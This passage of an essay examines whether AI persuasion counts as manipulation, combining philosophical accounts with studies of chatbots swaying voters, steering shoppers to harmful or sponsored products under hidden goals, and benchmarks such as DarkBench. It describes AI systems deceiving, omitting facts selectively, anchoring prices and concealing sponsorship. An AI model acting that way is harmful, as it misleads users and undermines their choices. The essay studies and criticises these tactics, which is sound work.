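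Breakey gives three reasons to think that Anna wrongs Bob, all based on autonomy. First, Bob hasn't consented to being persuaded this way. Anna seems to be a frank and well-informed partner in the discussion, which makes her more convincing, and her method would stop working if he knew about it. Second, she fails to respect him as a thinker, because she has decided in advance that he would reason badly and has done part of his reasoning for him. Third, she interferes with his authority over his own life, since the choices he later bases on this belief are less fully his own.

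Breakey adds that even if Anna is right about abortion, Bob's new belief is fragile. He may abandon it when he learns the facts she withheld, and he may stop trusting her. He has also lost a chance to find out what was wrong with his reasoning.

The definition excludes a lot of ordinary argument. Anna may emphasise the points she finds most telling and, if time is short, leave out the rest, though lack of time is a weaker excuse in a long conversation. She isn't manipulating Bob if he already knows the facts she omits, if she omits them only to avoid a tedious digression, or if he should expect one-sided arguments, as people do from a salesperson or a politician. Expectations are less clear with a doctor. Patients may expect her to argue for the treatment she recommends, but also to tell them whatever they would want to know before they consent.

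Breakey's case looks like a counterexample to Noggle's 1996 trickery account. By her own standards, Anna is protecting Bob from an error, so she isn't trying to lead him astray. A defender of the account could say that she is being paternalistic but not manipulative. A better reply is that Anna relies on Bob's false belief that she is telling him everything she knows that he would want to consider. This also explains why rational manipulation depends on what the listener expects, since someone listening to a salesperson doesn't have that false belief.

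### Can a chatbot be like Anna?

An AI system that withholds true but misleading facts seems to have less excuse than Anna. It could mention the facts about fetal development and then explain why they don't settle the question. Anna could do this too, but she might say she didn't have time, and a system that writes 300 words in a second doesn't have that excuse.

The people who run the system may not satisfy Breakey's condition of sincerity either. The firm that builds a chatbot for supporters of the city's charge could sell it to the charge's opponents the next day. Breakey's definition doesn't cover persuaders who don't believe their own conclusion, but he says that argument outside the definition may still be morally wrong. Unlike the firm, Anna can at least say that she was trying to bring Bob to the truth.

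What users expect matters more. If a chatbot introduces itself as part of the campaign for the charge, Marta has good reason to look elsewhere for the other side. If she asks a general-purpose assistant, she is closer to one of Breakey's unclear cases, someone buying a car from his best friend. Breakey thinks the buyer may reasonably expect friendship to outweigh the usual sales talk. Similarly, people who use the same assistant for recipes and tax forms probably don't expect it to argue like a salesperson when they ask about a vote.

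Chatbot users may not expect politics. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist of persuasion quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, imagines someone who asks a chatbot about a dish for dinner and is told that it is Kamala Harris's favourite. Even if the remark is true, it doesn't help the person decide what to eat or how to vote.

Even a developer who wanted to protect users from misleading facts would have to decide which facts are misleading. Breakey points out that people tend to overrate their own rationality, and that a state authority that sets out to suppress falsehoods may go on to suppress awkward truths. A company whose assistant answers millions of people faces the same temptation.

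Researchers can test for selective omission without knowing what anyone intended. They could give the system two invented voters, one like Marta and one who is identical except that she works a later shift and takes the bus. A system that tailors for relevance will mention the four o'clock start more often to the driver, while one that omits selectively will mention it less often to her, because she is the one it would put off.

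### How much does personal information help?

Microtargeting means choosing political messages for individuals or small groups based on data about them. Some people fear that a system that knows someone well enough can persuade her of almost anything. The evidence for this is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Matz and colleagues that messages generative AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that microtargeted messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

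The largest test is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. To personalise the arguments, they gave some models the participant's first rating and reasons for it. They also trained models on conversations labelled with people's views and nine further details, such as age and party. They used similar data to train a system that picked the reply most likely to persuade each person. Personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, and no method added more than one point.

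Akbulut and colleagues suggest that researchers may disagree partly because they define and carry out personalisation differently. A psychological profile, for example, may be more useful to a persuader than someone's age and party. The comparison also understates how much tailoring happens in a conversation, because even a chatbot that starts with no information about Marta can respond when she mentions her son. The 0.43 points measure only what a persuader gains from having information in advance.

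So it seems unlikely that a file on Marta would let a campaign persuade her of almost anything. But to choose what to leave out, the campaign needs to know only that she drives to work before five, and selective omission can wrong her even if it changes few votes on average. It also shows why Jongepier and Klenk call personalisation and opacity "aggravating factors" in online manipulation. If the campaign put its arguments on a poster, opponents could write the hours underneath, but nobody else sees what a chatbot tells Marta in private.

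### Persuasion by the number of facts

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Telling models to present facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

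Larger models were also more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o of roughly the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial training. The researchers would expect a smaller difference from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The gains in persuasion came with losses in accuracy. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' 466,769 claims were more accurate than not. But when the researchers asked the more persuasive version of GPT-4o for facts and evidence, the figure was 62 per cent, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

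Hause Lin and colleagues found something similar in real election campaigns, using chatbots that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024 and for candidates in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the chatbots had instructions to stay respectful and factual and to tailor their arguments to each person's stated political preferences. Science News reported that, among the roughly 2,300 Americans, Harris supporters moved almost 4 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris, which was seldom enough to change how they planned to vote. It also reported that, among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opponents moved about 10 points.

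Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect in the United States remained a month later. Giving factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success among the 27 rhetorical strategies the chatbots used, while emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive. Most of the claims were accurate, but chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

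Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study, reports that these participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. So on Breakey's definition, a chatbot that left out Harris's weak points wasn't rationally manipulating anyone. But people can know that a speaker is partisan without knowing which of its claims are false.

### Against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports another set of experiments, which compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, without learning whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international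 competition. The debaters chose the policy questions and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (100-point scale) | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online recruits | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

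The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed. Without the limit, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. The limit also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

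The AI had instructions to persuade by giving information, so its reliance on facts does not show how chatbots behave without those instructions. But human persuaders who made more claims also tended to do better. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

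Facts also got people to give money. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 explained concretely what a donation to Save the Children achieves, and participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give. Compared with a control group, they gave 21 pence more, and people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that earlier work found information-heavy conversations less effective at getting people to take political action, so facts may not be the best way to change every kind of behaviour.

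There is some evidence that people thought about the AI's messages at least as carefully as they thought about the human persuaders' messages. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect. If the AI had won because its long, fast messages left people less chance to think of objections, we might expect its effect to have faded faster than the humans', since opinions formed without much thought tend not to last.

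### What is left to object to

If AI persuades people mainly by giving them claims to consider, then most AI persuasion does not count as manipulation under the bypass account. Participants read the claims, could reply to them, and changed their minds. Anyone who still thinks some of these conversations were manipulative has to object on other grounds, such as whether the claims were true, what the system left out, or whether the persuader cared if they were true.

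Accuracy is the most urgent of these because readers are bad at judging it. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had made things up. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A false claim also leaves Marta with a false belief, which is a faulty state on the trickery account even if she reasoned well from it.

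But a chatbot doesn't need to lie to persuade people. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They conclude that inaccuracy is probably a by-product of trying to say so much. David Rand, who worked on both that study and Lin's, told Science News that a persuader who needs many facts will run out of good ones and start using worse ones.

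A system trained only to persuade therefore has no incentive either to prefer or to avoid false claims. Klenk compares this indifference to truth with that of Frankfurt's bullshitter. A system that holds thousands of conversations a day will often be wrong, and nothing in its training will correct it. When the researchers had another model pick the most persuasive of several replies, the share of accurate claims from the open-source models they tested fell by about two percentage points. As with the shop assistant, this indifference is a reason to distrust the system, but it doesn't settle whether the system manipulated Marta in a particular conversation.

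Fact-checking won't catch selective omission, because everything the campaign tells Marta about the school could be true. The experiments counted the claims that persuaders made but not the relevant facts they left out, so they don't show how common selective omission is. To measure that, researchers would have to list the considerations that matter to a voter like Marta and check which ones never come up.

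It also matters why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible explanations, and their data don't favour any of them. One is that each new claim adds a little support, so that a long list of true and relevant claims would be good rational persuasion. Another is that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument the listener cares about. The system could then appeal to Marta's concern for her son without knowing about it, which would help explain why personal information adds so little.

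Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If Marta reads 37 true claims and concludes, without weighing any of them, that the campaign must have a point, the length of the list has persuaded her, even though the campaign gave her plenty of reasons.

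## Is it manipulation to exploit a cognitive bias?

Treating a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case is a mental shortcut. It often works, because people with a strong case usually have more to say, but it fails with a chatbot that can write 37 claims for either side. Psychologists call this kind of predictable error a cognitive bias. Someone who knows about a bias can use it to steer people without telling them anything false.

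### Frames, anchors and scarcity

Dr. Rasmussin put Ms. Jackson off her treatment by telling her that 10 per cent of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90 per cent do. This is a framing effect. A surgeon can also use it to encourage an operation, since patients seem more likely to choose one if they hear the survival rate.

McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) ran the original medical experiment, reported in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some people read about the chances of living after each treatment and others about the chances of dying. In all three groups, those who read about living found surgery substantially more attractive, relative to radiation, than those who read about dying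 did. Physicians showed the effect too, so medical training doesn't seem to remove it.

A year earlier, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had reported similar reversals in choices about money and human lives, in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). They asked students how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the options described how many people would live, 72 per cent chose to save 200 for certain rather than gamble on saving everyone. When the same options described how many would die, most of another group preferred the gamble. But framing doesn't always work this way. *Numbers do not add up* (2021) investigates a reverse pattern with medical treatments, so a surgeon can't be sure which wording will move a particular patient.

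Anchoring is the tendency of the first number people see to pull their later judgments towards it, so that a 700-euro washing machine looks cheaper after a 1,900-euro one. False scarcity means rushing people by pretending that something is about to run out, as the shop did when it claimed in its email that only two coats were left. It is the easiest of the three to judge because it is a lie.

### Does it matter that some frame is unavoidable?

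Not every nudge uses a bias. Nutrition labels inform people, though even they may steer shoppers towards thinking about health instead of taste. Philosophers argue more about nudges that rely on framing or other processes people don't notice in themselves.

Some defenders of these nudges point out that nobody can present a choice without pushing people in some direction. A surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate has to say one first, and a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. If people will be pushed anyway, it seems harmless to choose the push that helps them.

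The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that using non-rational influence on purpose isn't made acceptable by the fact that we can't avoid all such influence. It gives the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Someone was going to bump the rival anyway, but that doesn't excuse Jones.

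Surgeons can't avoid framing a risk in some way, but that alone doesn't excuse the frame they choose. It doesn't follow that deliberate framing is always wrong. Suppose Jones, on a crowded subway, has to lean on somebody and deliberately leans on a large man to spare a frail one. He is taking advantage of the crowding on purpose, yet few people would object. So we still have to ask which choice the surgeon's wording pushes the patient toward, and why. Unlike Jones, who has to lean on somebody, a surgeon can also give both the survival and mortality rates, so that the patient can at least notice that they describe the same risk.

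Many philosophers have tried to sort nudges by the psychological mechanism they use, but the encyclopedia reports no consensus on which mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. One reason may be that the same nudge can work differently on different people. Suppose an employer puts new staff into a pension scheme unless they opt out. One never reads the letter and stays in by inertia. Another reads it, infers that the employer thinks the scheme is good, and stays in for that reason. The second has responded to evidence, though perhaps weak evidence, so we can't decide whether defaults are manipulative without asking how they work on the people they affect. Even if philosophers agreed on which mechanisms are manipulative, that wouldn't settle what the employer should do, since several think that some manipulative nudges are justified.

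### One assistant, two tactics

Suppose Nadia asks an AI shopping assistant for a washing machine and expects to pay about 450 euros. The assistant first shows her one for 1,900 euros, because its training rewarded it for sales and people spend more after seeing a high price. She doesn't want that one, but it makes the next machine, at 700 euros, look cheap. She buys the 700-euro machine, although a 450-euro one would have done everything she needs.

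Nadia has also told the assistant that she wants to save 150 euros a month for an evening course in bookkeeping. Every payday it shows her a budget with a box, already ticked, that moves 150 euros into her savings. She didn't ask for the tick and can remove it in a second, but like most people she usually leaves such boxes as she finds them. If she had to tick the box herself, in some months she would spend the money instead.

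| Is it manipulation? | High price first | Ticked savings box |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass account, strict reading | No. Nadia compares the machines and decides. | Yes, if she never notices the box. |
| Bypass account, loose reading | Yes. The first price sways her without being a reason to pay more. | Yes. A tick that is already there is no reason to save. |
| Trickery account | Yes. It distorts her sense of what is expensive. | No. It helps her do what she thinks she has most reason to do. |
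| Reason-tracking account (Klenk's version) | Yes. The assistant would start high whatever she needed. | Yes, if it ticks the box only because this works. |
| Hidden-influence account | Yes, if she can't easily tell what the first price is doing to her. | Yes, if she can't easily tell what the tick is doing to her. |

The pressure account doesn't apply to either tactic, since Nadia feels no pressure.

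Apart from the strict bypass account, the accounts mostly agree about the high price. The assistant exploits a weakness in Nadia's judgment, as Owen exploited Rosa's panic at spreadsheets, even if 700 euros is a fair price for the machine. It doesn't need to mislead her about any price. Sunstein describes a hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out 90 dollars of compulsory fees, so its guests have a false belief about the cost. Nadia knows exactly what each machine costs, but she goes wrong in comparing them. A defender of the assistant could say that it was giving her useful information about the range of prices, but then it should have shown her the 450-euro machine as well.

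The accounts disagree about the savings box because it works by a non-rational method but helps Nadia carry out her own plan. The box tends to count as manipulative on accounts that focus on how an influence works. The trickery account focuses on where the influence leads, and the box brings Nadia closer to her own view of what she should do. Renzo's account is harder to apply. Inertia isn't a good reason to save, so the box may seem to get Nadia to do the right thing for the wrong reason. But she made her plan for a good reason, and the box only makes an impulse less likely to undo it.

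The trickery account's verdict seems better as long as she still wants to follow the plan. Suppose her boiler breaks in March and she tells the assistant that she needs every euro for the repair. If it ticks the box anyway, relying on her not to notice, it is using her inertia against her judgment. In another of Sunstein's cases, a city makes clean energy the default, though customers can opt out to save money. This may be good policy, but if a household would rather have the cheaper tariff, the default doesn't help it follow its own plan. The city has to justify the default by its benefits to other people, or make the choice so clear that inertia has little effect.

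The developer of an AI assistant also can't easily claim that a default is unavoidable. A box on a paper form has to be either ticked or empty, but the assistant can ask, "Shall I put aside 150 euros for your course?" If the developer avoids the question because Nadia would sometimes say no, the default is there to keep her from deciding. If she finds the question annoying, she can tell the assistant to stop asking and save the money every month, and then the default is her own choice.

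### What happens when AI agents steer people's choices

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed imaginary decisions with an agent running on GPT-4o. About half the participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the shopper's budget and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription.

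A neutral agent tried to help. A second agent secretly aimed to steer people to a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics, including false urgency. People rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

| Decisions that moved to a harmful option | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
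| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these shifts. When the agent with the list discussed purchases, only 3 per cent of its replies used false urgency or scarcity, while 30 per cent encouraged pleasant associations with the harmful product and 23 per cent diverted attention from its drawbacks. The choices were imaginary, so people may have been less careful than they would be with their own money. But because the needs and budgets were fixed, the researchers could say which choices were mistakes. Outside a laboratory, they would have to judge mistakes by what a user like Nadia says she wants.

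Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, set up a choice closer to a real purchase. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and told them they would receive it. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five recent language models.

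| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

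(People who noticed no bias scored zero for accuracy.) About 20 per cent would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Putting books first, as the cafeteria manager does with salad, therefore did very little compared with what the chatbots said about them. The labels didn't significantly reduce the effect.

The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly, but people were most likely to choose one when the chatbot raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. Because the models chose their own tactics, this doesn't prove that the doubts caused the choices. But the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so there was no reason to be warier of the others. On the trickery account, the chatbot gave people a distorted comparison, much as the assistant did with Nadia.

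Salvi and colleagues also offered people a dollar instead of their book. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers infer that the chatbots created genuine conviction. They may be right, but a distorted comparison can also convince people, and most people in every group took the dollar. After participants learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them.

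Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Some first read cards that favoured one fund, and the others talked to a model with a hidden goal of promoting one. One version of the model also had instructions to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency or scarcity. Both versions switched more people's preferences than the cards did, and got more people to stake real bonus money, but the version with these instructions did no better than the other on either measure. In the health studies, where people chose between food supplements, it switched more preferences than the other version did.

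A tactic may therefore be common without being effective. None of these experiments tested an anchor or a ticked box on its own, so they don't show how much money either would have cost or saved Nadia.

### What DarkBench counts

A dark pattern is a design that steers users against their own intentions, often for profit. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models for six dark patterns, using 660 prompts written to provoke them. The six are favouring the developer's own products, fostering a false friendship to keep users, sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rewording it. Three language models judged the answers.

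Across 14 models, the judges found a dark pattern in 48 per cent of conversations. Sneaking was the most common, at 79 per cent, and sycophancy the least, at 13 per cent. Model averages ranged from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These are all older models, and the prompts were meant to bring out bad behaviour, so the figures don't show how often today's users encounter it.

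The DarkBench score doesn't measure manipulation either. A model that writes a misleading story because a user asked for one has produced harmful content, but it hasn't manipulated that user. DarkBench also rates replies without testing their effects on people, so it can't show whether a false friendship kept anyone online.

None of the six categories covers anchors, defaults or false scarcity, but a developer could test for them in a similar way. For example, she could give the shopping assistant several customers who each have 450 euros to spend, and record which washing machine it shows them first.

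## Where do laws, AI companies and safety tests draw the line?

A developer can test a shopping assistant on invented customers to find out which washing machine it shows them first, but she needs a rule to judge whether showing them that one is acceptable. Legislators, AI companies and safety testers have to write such rules before philosophers agree on what manipulation is, so they have each adopted working definitions, most of which draw on several philosophical accounts.

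### The EU's ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits several AI practices, two of which concern manipulation. The first, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is the use of "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The second is exploiting a vulnerability that people have because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. This ban also applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

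The word "subliminal" fits the hidden-influence account, "deceptive" fits the trickery account, and the condition about informed decisions resembles the version of the bypass account on which manipulators subvert reason. Article 5 doesn't define "manipulative", so regulators and courts have to rely heavily on the other conditions. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* discuss the technique, the distortion of behaviour and the harm in turn. According to *Prohibited practices*, published by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a practice must meet all of these conditions to be banned. It also states that the bans aim to prevent manipulation that reduces people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends", wording that resembles Kant's.

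The Commission originally proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The forum still describes the ban as aimed at influence that people don't notice. That seems narrower than the final wording, which could cover a companion app that openly begs a user to stay. The forum also thinks the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. The word "purposefully" suggests otherwise, but the phrase about aim *or effect* supports the forum's interpretation, under which a shop couldn't defend its software's false emails by saying that nobody had chosen them.

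The shop would probably not breach Article 5 anyway, because buying a coat in a hurry is hardly significant harm. Neither would Nadia's assistant, which got her to spend 250 euros more than she needed to. Even a subliminal message might be legal under this article. If an app could use hidden flashes to make Marek give up smoking, it would bypass his reason completely, but he would be healthier for it. The Bundesnetzagentur's stated aim is Kantian, while the harm condition mostly protects people's welfare. EU consumer law narrows this gap by forbidding many false sales claims, but it does little for someone who objects that an app made up his mind for him.

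Developers of general-purpose AI models can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice under the Act, which covers harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, point out that the Code, like Article 5, defines such manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes. A developer who wants to comply therefore has to predict how a model will affect people who haven't used it yet.

### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

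Cass Sunstein is more concerned with smaller losses. He thinks Kantians and people who care mainly about welfare can both accept a moral right not to be manipulated, though for different reasons. He is more cautious about a general legal right, because a vague one could forbid much of ordinary life. In his 2025 book, he proposes starting with bans on particular practices, because he thinks some manipulators are in effect thieves who take people's money or time without their real consent.

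Sunstein's hotel that hides 90 dollars of compulsory fees is a good example, and so is the email about the last two coats. He defines manipulation as a kind of trickery that fails to respect people's ability to choose after reflection, which combines the trickery account with a Kantian idea of respect. But the comparison with theft doesn't fit everything the definition covers. A campaign that keeps Marta from learning when the driving charge starts targets her vote, not her money or her time.

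A list of forbidden practices is easy to apply. A hotel, for example, knows whether its advertised price includes the fees. But a list is also easy to get around, because software that tries thousands of messages and keeps whatever sells may find a tactic that no list forbids.

### What companies ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised not to allow the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". OpenAI rewrote much of the Spec in October 2026 but kept this promise, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

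The promise doesn't define manipulation, but the rest of the new Spec gives a better idea of what worries OpenAI. One of its five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is close to Kantian rational agency. A model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but OpenAI doesn't want it to treat its prediction of what the user will decide as "a decision the user has already made".

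Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes examples from the new Spec that apply this idea. In one, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate pudding. The model should ask him once whether he wants to make an exception, and place the order if he says yes. This is a sensible way to treat someone like Nadia, whose savings box arrives already ticked. In another example, a user tells the model to use any means to get an airline to drop a 150-dollar fee, and the model learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved customers. The model mustn't invent a death in the family, so the rules protect the airline's staff as well as the user.

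Clubic reports that, under the Spec, ChatGPT also shouldn't tailor its answers to what it knows about users without their realising. A committed Democrat who asks about a Supreme Court decision, for example, should get the arguments on both sides unless she has explicitly asked for a partisan view. Under this rule, an assistant that knew Marta drove to work before five couldn't quietly leave out the hours of the charge.

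But a campaign might still get the model to do so. Both developers and users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), and Marta isn't the developer of a campaign's chatbot. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI pledged never to use system messages, the background instructions that users don't normally see, to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity on purpose, but that pledge concerns OpenAI's own product. Whether a campaign's chatbot may omit the hours therefore depends on whether the omission counts as manipulation, which the Spec's main promise doesn't settle. OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

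Anthropic comes closer to a definition in the constitution it published for its AI model, Claude, in January 2026. Anthropic asks Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds a rule of thumb that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

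These three ideas come from the bypass, trickery and hidden-influence accounts, and each makes up for a weakness in the others. The disclosure rule would allow a companion to plead openly that it is lonely, but the plea breaks the accuracy rule if the companion isn't lonely. The bypass rule might forbid an accurate warning about smoking, which the emotion rule allows. But the rules depend on the model's own judgment of what is accurate and relevant, so a model that wrongly concludes Marek ought to be terrified of his cough will also conclude that it may frighten him. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. If he is right, Anthropic is closer to Marcia Baron, who treats manipulativeness as a vice, and it is hard for outsiders to test for a vice in a single conversation.

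### Google DeepMind's definition

In a March 2026 study, Akbulut and colleagues turned a definition of manipulation into something they could measure. The study gives the method behind the manipulation results in Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro. They define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening her capacity to reason, which is the bypass account. They add that manipulators may do this by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and that manipulation leaves the target in what Noggle calls a faulty mental state, which is the trickery account.

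They then distinguish two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the wrong done by trying to subvert someone's deliberation, whether or not it works. *Outcome harm* occurs if the attempt changes the person's beliefs or actions in a way that is bad for them. Article 5 is mostly about outcome harm, while a Kantian would care mostly about process harm. Noggle's interrogator, who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, causes process harm to prevent a great deal of outcome harm.

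The study measured process harm by counting manipulative cues in what the model wrote. The eight cues come from work by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues in 2024:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- turning people against an out-group ("othering and maligning")
- making people doubt their sources of information
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

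For outcome harm, the researchers measured changes in beliefs and behaviour.

### Nine studies in three countries

Besides finance and health, the researchers studied opinions on public policy in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public places. A third then read cards that argued for one side. The others discussed the proposal with Gemini for at least five exchanges, without knowing it had instructions to promote one side.

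In the *explicit* condition, the researchers gave the model the hidden goal and told it to use the manipulative cues. In the *non-explicit* condition, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive people or make anything up. The finance and health studies used the same design.

The table shows how many of the people who began on the other side ended up on the promoted one.

| Topic | Cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and manipulative cues |
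|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy, as in finance, both versions of the model beat the cards, and telling the model to manipulate made no significant difference. In health, only the version explicitly told to manipulate beat the cards. The researchers suggest that safety training on medical topics may have made the model duller, and participants did find it more repetitive and less helpful on health. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they imitated user reviews.

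The effects on behaviour were smaller. About 40 per cent of people who talked to either version of the model signed a petition for the promoted side of a policy, compared with 34 per cent of those who read the cards. Donations to a campaign group did not differ significantly.

The researchers used another language model to count the cues in the policy conversations. It detected at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies in the explicit condition and 8.8 per cent in the non-explicit one. Replies with cues were more than three times as common in the explicit condition, but it changed hardly any more minds than the non-explicit one.

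Particular cues didn't consistently predict success either. People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their sources. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, in which case guilt would accompany failure without causing it.

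### Does counting cues measure manipulation?

On the trickery account, the cue for fear is a good one because it covers only exaggerated or invented dangers, so an accurate warning about emphysema doesn't count. The cue for guilt covers making someone feel that she has done something wrong, even if she has, so Mike would be using it when he makes his daughter feel guilty about the money she embezzled. The cue for false urgency includes stressing a limited timeframe, and its definition doesn't require the deadline to be false. A chatbot that told a user her newspaper had printed a hoax could be marked for making her doubt her sources. If the judge followed these definitions literally, it would count some good advice as manipulation.

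The list also has no cue for selective omission, so a campaign chatbot that told Marta all about the air at her son's school but nothing about the four o'clock start would score zero. Nadia's assistant and the companion that offers to say "one more thing" might score zero too, because the list doesn't include flattery, anchors or appeals to curiosity.

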